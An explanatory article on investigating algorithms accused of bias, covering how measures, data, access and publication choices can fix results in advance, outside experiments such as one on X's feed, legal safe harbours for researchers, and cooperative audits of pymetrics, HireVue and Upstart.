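# How to investigate an algorithm accused of bias without deciding the answer in advance

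## What a bias investigation is and how its result can be fixed in advance

A bias investigation tests whether an automated system, such as a program that sorts job applications or ranks posts in a feed, treats groups of people differently without good reason. Such investigations are often accused of bias too. In July 2025 the social media company X refused to give French prosecutors its recommendation algorithm. X objected to two researchers who it said would examine the algorithm, and declared, "A predetermined outcome is not a fair one", as McNamee reported in *X refuses to hand over data for ‘politically motivated’ French probe*. According to ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, the prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm, over a confidential channel, and one of the two researchers denied being involved in the inquiry.

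Accusers make the opposite complaint about audits commissioned by the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how a weak or vaguely defined audit can give a company credit it has not earned. Even a harsh audit may not satisfy accusers. Facebook commissioned a review of its civil rights record in 2018, and the final report in 2020 was scathing, but the groups that had demanded the review stayed sceptical because the company had committed to so little.

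### Disparity, bias and unlawful discrimination

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening program passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures to explain the arithmetic of hiring audits. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. The gap between the rates is a disparity, which means a measured difference in how a system treats two groups, before any judgment about its cause or legality.

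Now suppose that the screen marks down gaps in employment, and that more of the women had taken time off to raise children. Whether this makes the screen biased depends on a standard that can't be derived from the arithmetic. If unbroken employment predicts good work, an employer who thinks hiring should follow expected performance will call the disparity justified, while someone who thinks hiring should not penalise parents for parenting will disagree. A finding of bias therefore requires a stated standard, legal or ethical, under which the disparity is unjustified.

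Unlawful discrimination is narrower still, because it is a breach of a particular law, which a court or agency has to establish. American employment law lets an employer defend a screen with unequal results by showing that its criteria are job-related and necessary to the business. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Gerchick and colleagues point out that the federal employment regulator describes the rule as "merely a rule of thumb". The screen above has a ratio of exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would be 0.78, but that difference alone could not settle whether the employer broke the law.

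### What an accusation adds

Many audits begin without an accusation. An audit is a systematic test of a system against a stated question or standard, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires one every year from employers that use automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer posts a summary. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) want all compliance audits to use public criteria of this kind, definite enough for an auditor to determine whether the system meets each one.

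An accusation already contains a hypothesis, such as that the screen turns women away because they are women. Usually, the public also expects a particular answer, and each of the two parties stands to lose something if the answer goes against them. The stakes can also rise during the investigation, as in the French case, where investigating judges took charge in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

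A bias investigation can reasonably start from a hypothesis, because a specific claim is easier to test and refute than a general request to look for bias. The investigation is flawed if its procedure can return only one answer.

### Where the conclusion can enter early

The result of an investigation into the hiring screen can be fixed in advance through the question, the measure, the choice of investigator, the data, the analysis or the decision to publish. Each of these can favor a finding of bias or a finding of no bias.

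An investigator who asks how the screen harms women has already assumed that it does. One who wants to clear the program can ask whether it takes sex as an input. The truthful answer is very likely no, but it leaves the penalty for employment gaps unexamined. A statute can also narrow the question. New York's audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a screen that rejected every applicant over fifty could go through one with no bias found.

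The choice of measure can affect the result more than most people expect. Comparing raw pass rates counts against the screen any difference in qualifications that existed before anyone applied. Comparing only men and women with identical employment records leads to the opposite error, because it removes the mechanism in dispute. The long dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, centred on a choice between measures. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) measures both errors. The study simulates cities where a decision system is fair by construction but outcomes cluster by neighbourhood for harmless reasons, then compares each city with a declared baseline of what a fair world would look like. When the baseline assumed that outcomes depend on merit alone, as most analysts would by default, the test flagged 15.9% of the fair cities as unfair.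 With the correct baseline, it flagged 5.3%. But a baseline can also be so flexible that it explains away real unfairness. Among cities where the system was unfair, the test detected 46.6% with one setting and 14.6% with a more flexible one.

If the screen is a language model, the layout of the test can also affect the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, using names to signal race and gender. When they showed a model one application under four names of different races, the model ranked all four equal every time. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. Layout can also create an apparent bias. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 rank positions, about as much as any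 demographic effect in the study, so an investigator who always listed men first could make a model appear to prefer men.

The choice of investigator can also influence the result. A group that campaigns against automated hiring would find a clean result awkward to publish, and may not search very hard for an innocent explanation. A firm that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to stop looking for bias early. Gerchick and colleagues found one New York auditor who reported that tools had "passed" various standards, in some cases with demographic data missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which this auditor had recorded a failure. The tools may have been good, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the reports.

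Either side can use missing data to support its case. Suppose ten more people applied to the screen without stating their sex, and all ten were women. If the screen rejected them all, the women's selection rate is 40/110 and the impact ratio falls to 0.73; if it passed them all, the rate is 50/110 and the ratio rises to 0.91. The accuser can quote 0.73 and the operator 0.91, and both figures are arithmetically correct. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the New York audits, 83% of which reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. An operator can also rely on data that could not reveal bias in its system. At least one audit in the collection used applicant scores from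 a random-number generator.

Even when both sides agree on the data, each can choose an analysis that favors its case. A standard significance test on 50 passes against 40 gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the employer can truthfully announce that it found no significant difference. But the same figures are compatible with anything from a four-point advantage for women to a 24-point advantage for men, so the announcement is very weak evidence of fairness. An accuser can split the applicants by age, department and month until a disparity appears. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an analysis in which such choices gave a single model very different fairness scores, enough to let an interested party "hack" the measure. Honest analysts can also get misleading results.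 In one of their side experiments, Vohra and Ravikiran saw an apparent disparity of 0.32 against Black-named applicants, which shrank to 0.01 once they compared the groups on the same applications.

The last step that can fix the result is the decision to publish. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits that New York requires and found 18 reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, which would explain why so few published ratios were low. Wright and colleagues could not prove this, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. However, Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, and 53% contained at least one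 ratio below 0.8, so a fair number of employers did publish unwelcome results. Selective publication can also favor a finding of bias. A newspaper that tests six employers' screening tools and writes only about the worst one misleads its readers, even if all its numbers are correct.

### Who audits, and how much they can see

In a first-party audit, the operator examines its own system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) defines a second-party audit as one that the operator commissions from a separate organisation, and gives Facebook's civil rights audit as an example. A third-party audit, strictly speaking, is done by someone the operator neither chose nor pays.

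Practitioners use the last term much more loosely. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them, from self-review up to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access. Most "third-party" algorithm audits today fall one step below the top of that scale, where a separate organisation does the audit but the audited company pays for it. Lam and colleagues would still call such an auditor independent, as financial auditing allows, if there were rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal stakes that could sway the investigator's judgment. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that there is no consensus on what "independent auditor" means, so the label alone is not a good reason to trust an audit.

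An investigator with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. On the hiring screen, they could submit pairs of applications and record which ones pass. An investigator with white-box access can also inspect the system's internal workings, and might find the penalty for employment gaps written there. Most research on platform algorithms has inferred their behaviour from outputs, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), and has therefore learned more about effects than about causes.

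Limited access can leave an audit without an answer. In the tests reported in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor who saw only the system's final decisions rarely reached a wrong verdict, but often reached none when data were scarce and the gap was close to the threshold. With white-box access, someone must still verify that the program being inspected is the one the operator runs. Access also doesn't guarantee independence, since an employee may be able to see everything but not be allowed to publish any of it.

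### Would both sides have accepted the procedure?

The test for all of these choices is whether both sides would have accepted the procedure before knowing the result. This shifts the argument from the investigators' motives to the steps they took, which anyone can inspect. The employer and the rejected applicants might agree beforehand to compare pass rates among people who meet the advertised requirements, to report the ratio under both extreme assumptions about missing data, and to publish whatever the result is. Once they know the figure, each side has a reason to find fault with whichever term hurt it. This is the reason for pre-registration, which means depositing a date-stamped record of the questions, measures and analysis before anyone sees the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes another term that both sides could plausibly accept, which is to give the company a structured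 chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

This test can fail. A party that expects to lose can reject every procedure, so a refusal should carry little weight unless that party names an alternative it would accept. Two parties who are tired of a dispute can also agree on a study too small to detect any bias, and the applicants with the most at stake may have no say in that agreement.

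There are four main views on how to keep an investigation's result from being fixed in advance. Some people think investigators should work without the operator's permission, because whoever grants access can shape the result. Others think only the operator's cooperation yields data good enough to support a finding either for or against bias. A third group trusts neither arrangement and wants public authorities to compel disclosure, with legal safeguards for the accused. A fourth doubts that any measure of bias is neutral and wants investigators to state and defend the values behind the one they choose.

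## The case for investigators who need no permission

Academics, journalists and civil society groups who test systems from outside tend to think investigators should not need the operator's permission. They argue that an operator who can refuse, delay or edit an investigation controls its result, even if the investigators are honest. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, calls an audit "permissionless" when the company neither knows about it nor has agreed to it.

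Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argue for investigators who don't need the operator's permission, partly by describing investigations that operators controlled. By their account, Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Social scientists who tried to work with Facebook received late, incomplete data without clear definitions of the variables.

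Outsiders have also found problems that official testers missed. The US standards agency, NIST, tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. It measured those differences in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and reported that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. After Facebook said it would stop discrimination in its job and housing ads, repeated audits showed that it continued.

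Raji and colleagues call outsiders' lack of access the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing, and they want vetted outsiders to have access that doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill.

Outsiders choose their own targets, though, and an operator can fairly ask why they chose this one. Usually somebody has complained in public. Complaints can be informative, and in one analysis that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, so an investigator who follows complaints may overlook the people with the most serious problems. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting incidents, with extra effort to hear from groups that rarely report. Even then, a finding against one company would not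 show that its competitors are any better.

### How to test a system from outside

The oldest method is the paired test. To try it on the hiring screen, an investigator writes an application, makes a copy with one trait changed, usually through the name, submits both and records which ones pass, then repeats this with many applications. Suppose the investigator submits 400 pairs, each with one man's name and one woman's. In 40 pairs only one application passes, and in 30 of those it is the man's. If sex made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 such tests.

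*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces such tests to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which people posed as tenants and buyers. Later researchers switched to written applications. In one well-known study, two economists sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, and applicants with Black-sounding names got markedly fewer callbacks.

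Because the method began with activists, operators sometimes object that people with a grievance will find what they are looking for. The paired design partly answers this, because the employer decides which application passes and a sceptic can repeat the test. But the investigator still chooses the names and the settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition product, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its recommended 99% confidence threshold for public safety uses. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the default, and so closer to what customers would do. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing a product as people actually use it, which seems right, but testing at both thresholds would have left much less to dispute.

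Paired tests also examine only one step of a process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and they found substantial further discrimination after the callback. A test that varies only the name would also miss the penalty for employment gaps.

For a social media feed, the equivalent of a fictitious applicant is a test account, often called a sock puppet. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes a test run during the 2022 US midterm elections, in which a script logged each account in every morning and evening for just over three weeks, at random times within a set window. At each login it saved the first 50 posts from the algorithmic feed and the first 50 from the chronological one. Since both feeds belong to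 the same account, the difference between them is a fair measure of what the algorithm adds and removes. But a script doesn't linger over posts or argue with other users, so an algorithm that responds to such behaviour may treat it differently from a person.

Real users can donate their data instead. For a study published in 2026, 715 American users of X completed a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). The algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with the users' values. The researchers suggest this happens because people reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm responds to the replies, according to Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026). Democrats were affected more, as Bonk (2026) noted in *Study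 finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

An operator has records on every user, while these researchers had 715 volunteers, and people who install research software may not be typical. The operator can also change the system after the study. According to IT之家, X's former head of product said the platform had since cut such content by an order of magnitude. If so, the criticism may have done some good, but outsiders would have to repeat the study to check his claim.

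Donated data show what people saw but not how it changed them. To measure that effect, researchers randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), participants installed an extension for Facebook, X and Reddit, which for some of them replaced the platform's ranking with one of five new ones. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarization, positive experiences and active time on the platform. This is a good way to test alternatives to an operator's algorithm, but testing the accused algorithm itself requires comparing people who use it with people who don't.

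### The experiment on X's feed

In 2023, X offered every user a choice of two feeds. "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. "For you" used an algorithm to reorder posts and add some from other accounts. Researchers could therefore run an experiment without X's help by paying people to stick to one feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks that summer and surveyed them before and after. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed because it was the default. The study is therefore two experiments. It measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on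 the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. Both experiments compare people who switched with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
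| Holds a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The estimates are imprecise. The true shift in policy priorities, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that effects of this size are small by convention but appeared after only seven weeks.

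People changed their views on particular issues but not their party loyalty. On a combined measure of partisanship and hostility towards the other party, the estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that switching the algorithm off has little effect because users keep following the accounts it led them to. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. In the chronological feed, 27% of posts came from news organisations and 22% from political activists. In the algorithmic feed, the shares were 11% and 27%. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts 32% and 33%. People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological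 feeds, which contain only accounts they follow, had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Users keeping those accounts could explain why an earlier experiment with Meta, which only switched algorithms off, found no effect on political attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed reacted differently to the same posts, since they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Adjusting for these traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

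The team pre-registered the experiment on 22 May 2023, before the American survey began in July. *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), the registry entry, specifies two groups, a six-week trial and some broad outcomes: Twitter activity, well-being and political attitudes, including views on current events. Some fields are not public. The public ones contain no analysis plan and no mention of dividing participants by the feed they started with.

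The results depend heavily on that division. The simplest comparison that fits the entry is between everyone assigned to the algorithmic feed and everyone assigned to the chronological one. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, that difference is about 0.02 standard deviations on the combined index, too small to distinguish from zero. It is this small because most participants belonged to the group that showed almost no effect.

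The division is still reasonable. Starting to use an algorithm and stopping are different changes, and the researchers asked people which feed they used before assigning them to one. The combined index also makes it harder to suspect that they reported only the questions that showed an effect. However, Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected the asymmetry to be so clear. A second experiment with the division in its registered plan would make the result much harder to dispute.

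Four outside academics who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all considered the work rigorous but warned against applying its results to other countries. One of them, Ramón Salaverría, thought working without X had strengthened the study's independence. But it also meant that the researchers lacked X's records and had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had kept to the assigned feed, which 85% said they had. The sample was also too small for reliable conclusions about subgroups, although the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

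### Effects without motives

The experiment is good evidence that X's algorithm changed some users' opinions in the summer of 2023. It can't show that anyone at X wanted this, or which part of the system was responsible. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. Timothy Graham, who studies digital platforms in Australia, calls X's algorithms "an editorial force" and wants governments to mandate transparency.

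The study's data fit both descriptions. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, as one would expect if the algorithm rewards popularity. But an algorithm that rewarded popularity and also gave conservative posts a small boost could produce nearly the same feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk's preferences are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but to find out what X did in 2023, someone would have to examine the system's code and the company's records.

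Graham's own research has the same limit. Graham and a colleague found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, far more than views of other accounts' posts. X might have changed its algorithm that day, or people might have become much more interested in Musk because he had endorsed a presidential candidate hours after an attempt on the candidate's life.

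Experiments on individual users can also miss effects that reach all users at once. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to read. A participant who switches to the chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm. The experiment could therefore understate the algorithm's total influence, and a larger sample of readers would not correct that.

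### Legal risk and safe harbours

Outside investigators need no permission to ask questions, but some of their methods can get them sued. Many platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which rules out most sock puppets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading AI companies' terms have even prohibited safety and trustworthiness research, so researchers risk a ban or legal action.

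The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, is a more serious threat because it carries criminal penalties. The Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States (2021), ruling that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Copyright law forbids breaking digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office thinks some common ways of testing AI systems may not violate that ban. But the office granted no exemption, and other techniques could still break either law.

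Operators have some good reasons for these rules. Scraping can expose people who never agreed to be studied, and a platform can't easily tell a researcher's fake accounts from a fraudster's. But operators have also used legal threats against serious research. Raji and colleagues list a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying Facebook's ads, a threat from Instagram against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and subpoenas from the facial recognition company Clearview AI to civil society groups.

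A lawsuit can do harm even if it fails. In July 2026, Techdirt reported that a case accusing disinformation researchers of censorship had been dismissed, about three years after it began. Techdirt, a technology blog that had opposed the case throughout, argued that the lawsuit had already succeeded in silencing people.

Researchers can also face pressure from governments. In 2025 the US State Department announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in misinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation, according to Techdirt. A coalition of researchers sued, and in July 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the policy, finding that it probably targeted people for protected viewpoints, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists the lawsuit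 as still open.

Many researchers want a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee that nobody will punish them for work that follows agreed rules. Over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one in March 2024. The model comes from computer security, where the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop charging people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that research on AI safety and trustworthiness has no comparable protection. Security researchers also have an exemption from the copyright rules, but it must be renewed, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed 24 August 2026 as the deadline for renewal petitions.

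Raji and colleagues would attach conditions to any legal immunity for auditors. Professional standards would define when an auditor is liable, and auditors who sold a company's information to competitors or neglected privacy would lose their credentials. This seems fair because it gives the operator some protection without letting it choose the investigator.

In 2026 HackerOne, which pays people to find security flaws for its clients, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop describes it as a framework for AI companies to offer researchers similar protection. Companies that welcome scrutiny may well adopt it, but because it is voluntary, a company that fears an investigation can decline, and outsiders will still need its permission.

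A statute would not have this weakness. U.S. Senator Chris Coons proposed amending a bill on child sexual exploitation to create a safe harbour for research on online platforms, including research that uses publicly available information. Latvia consulted in August 2026 on protection for security researchers, according to *Policy Pulse*. Neither proposal had become law when it was published, and the Latvian one would do little for someone who opens test accounts to look for bias. The European Union instead gives some researchers a right to platforms' data.

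## The case for investigating with the operator's cooperation

Other investigators prefer to work with the operator, because only the operator has the real applications, the decisions and the code. A dispute over the online lender Upstart shows what an outsider can miss without them. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, published the results of a paired test. It had asked Upstart for quotes on a $30,000 loan to the same 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college on the form. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that the group had collected its quotes over two and a half months, during which the lending model and the person's credit report had both changed. By Upstart's account, these changes explained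 about half of the price differences. The group disagreed, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Settling the dispute would have required running both applications through the same version of the model, which only Upstart could do.

Access also makes a finding of no disparity more believable. An outsider may have sent the wrong test cases, while an investigator with every applicant's record can work out how large a disparity could have gone undetected. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this kind of investigation a "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Wilson also tests companies without their permission, so his case for cooperation rests on the contract rather than on trust in operators.

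### What the contract has to settle

An operator that pays for an audit and holds all the data could easily steer it. The contract should define the scope as a question with a definite answer before work starts, so that neither side can later swap it for an easier one. It should require the operator to hand over any data needed for the tests. It should also give the investigators the right to publish, and let the operator remove trade secrets from the report but not findings. The investigators' pay should not depend on the result, and the operator should not be able to dismiss them for a result it dislikes.

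Two of these contracts are public. Wilson posted the one for his team's audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out the terms for an investigation of Upstart.

| Term | pymetrics | Upstart |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the software apply the four-fifths rule as the company describes? | Does the lending model disadvantage a protected group, and would a fairer model predict as well? |
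| Data | Code, internal manuals and seven completed client projects, one with its full data | Loan data and other information the tests require, but source code only if the auditor needs it |
| Choice of tests | The auditors, who kept them secret | The auditor, after consulting both sides |
| Publication | Everything except code, data and manuals, once pymetrics had had 30 days to fix any problem | Public summaries, without specific test results |
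| Final word on the report | The auditors | The auditor, within those limits |
| Pay | A grant to the auditors' university, paid in full before they delivered their findings | Up to $1.75 million, whatever the result |

Upstart also agreed not to end the audit without good cause, which it would have to explain in writing to its accusers.

Auditors disagree about how much an operator may see before publication. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that she had turned down companies that demanded to review her audits first (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*). Both contracts above let the operator review the audit but leave the final decision to the auditor. This seems a fair compromise, since operators sometimes catch real mistakes.

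Wilson and his colleagues worried about taking the company's money, but decided that a norm of unpaid audits would shut out anyone without independent funds and exploit the graduate students who do much of the work. If the company pays in advance, it can't threaten to withhold the fee. Auditors may still hope for future work, however, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India found that who pays can affect what auditors report.

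### The audit that pymetrics passed

Pymetrics screens job applicants using twelve short computer games. An employer's best staff, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games first, and the software learns how their play differs from other people's. It then recommends applicants who play like those staff. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate group of past players, usually more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and race. It promises not to use the model if the impact ratio, the lowest group's pass rate divided by the highest group's, is below 0.8.

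In the summer of 2020 Wilson and colleagues read the code and confirmed that it calculated this ratio correctly and did not use sex or race to train the models. They then tried to cheat the fairness test by inventing data for an employer's best staff, as a client might, using a group of employees who were all alike or one person's games repeated 50 times. Every route through the code led to the test, and the auditors never got a biased model past it.

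However, nothing in the code prevented an employee from skipping the test and releasing a biased model by hand. To guard against this, pymetrics made its data scientists complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.

They also checked how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that groups differed in how much data they were missing and in how they played, so the median might misrepresent some of them. They filled the gaps using other methods and repeated the fairness test, and the model still passed at the thresholds pymetrics normally used.

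This was a serious attempt to find problems, and the auditors were free to publish any they found. But they had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict performance at work. The result is good evidence that pymetrics did what it promised, but it gives no reason to think the games are a good way to choose staff, because picking applicants by lottery would very probably pass the same fairness test.

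The auditors could not check whether the players in the fairness test resembled the applicants for a particular job, so they had to rely partly on an internal pymetrics study. They also assumed that the code they received was the code in use, although they watched an employee build and release a model with it.

Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. That would be a bad arrangement if the paper were the only account, but the auditors, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, also wrote a separate report on their own, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. At the company's request, the report omits one section, on how pymetrics trains its models. It refers readers to a less detailed description in the published paper.

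The audit covered the standard product as it stood in 2020. Harver, another hiring software company, bought pymetrics in 2022. Harver later had its Soft Skills Platform audited under New York's law, according to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025).

### HireVue and the press release

HireVue, the automated interview company, hired the consultancy ORCAA after facing accusations that its software was biased. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only ready-made assessments for graduates and others early in their careers. According to The Markup, the auditors interviewed job candidates, employers, HireVue staff and fairness experts about their concerns, but did not examine code or data.

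The interviews suggested that some groups of candidates may be less comfortable than others with being judged by software, as HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Fortune in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). If these candidates give up before the end, pass rates based on completed job interviews will miss them. ORCAA recommended that HireVue explain the process to candidates more clearly.

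In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The bracketed name makes the sentence sound as if it covers every HireVue assessment. The next sentence of the release stated which kind of assessment ORCAA had audited, but several publications still accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

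HireVue may not have been hiding anything. Zuloaga told The Markup that the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA itself had asked to focus on one use. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment, which illustrates why an auditor's right to publish should include a right to answer the operator's description of the results.

HireVue stopped analyzing candidates' faces at around the same time. In January 2023 it announced that another firm, DCI Consulting, had begun auditing its algorithms for race and gender bias under New York's proposed rules (HireVue, 2023). Those audits were to cover several job levels and uses, which matched the original accusation much better.

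### The Upstart monitorship

The dispute over Howard's graduates led to a more ambitious arrangement. After pressure from senators, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation), Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average test scores. It used graduates' incomes instead, and adjusted those figures so that colleges where most students belong to one minority would rank equally with others on average.

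In December 2020 Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. Both sides therefore accepted the investigator and the terms before knowing the result. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the groups promised not to sue over discrimination by its lending platform while the agreement lasted. But the monitor tested only the revised model, and took no position on whether the earlier one had treated Howard's graduates unfairly.

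Relman Colfax (2022) found no evidence that any single input stood in for race, national origin, sex or age, although its method could not detect combinations of inputs that might do so. It also found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants'. The contract barred the monitor from publishing specific results, so the public never learned how much less. Relman Colfax stressed that such gaps are common in lending and do not by themselves show that a lender broke the law. Upstart responded by calling the gaps "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

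American law may require a lender to replace a model that produces a disparity if a less discriminatory one would serve its business reasonably well. The monitor searched for such a model by trying many combinations of inputs and settings, and found one that would probably have qualified. In a paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety test of a new car, but Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor found the alternative. The monitor therefore recommended that the company repeat the search on later versions.

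Upstart and the monitor then disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up. Suppose Upstart's model scores 80 for accuracy on a sample of loans, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 82. A fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within that range. Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly. If the fairer one scored lower on nearly every sample, Upstart would conclude that it was less accurate, even if the difference was only one point.

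Upstart's method is better for finding out whether accuracy falls at all. The monitor was asking whether the fall would matter to the business, which is closer to the legal question, but its range measures that imperfectly. The range is based on sampling error, so it narrows as the sample grows, and a one-point loss that is acceptable in a small test could be unacceptable in a larger one.

Relman Colfax (2024) rejected Upstart's technical arguments but accepted that a court might side with the company. It also warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that their testing could become "window-dressing". The worry is reasonable because developers tune the original model to score as high as possible on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly lower.

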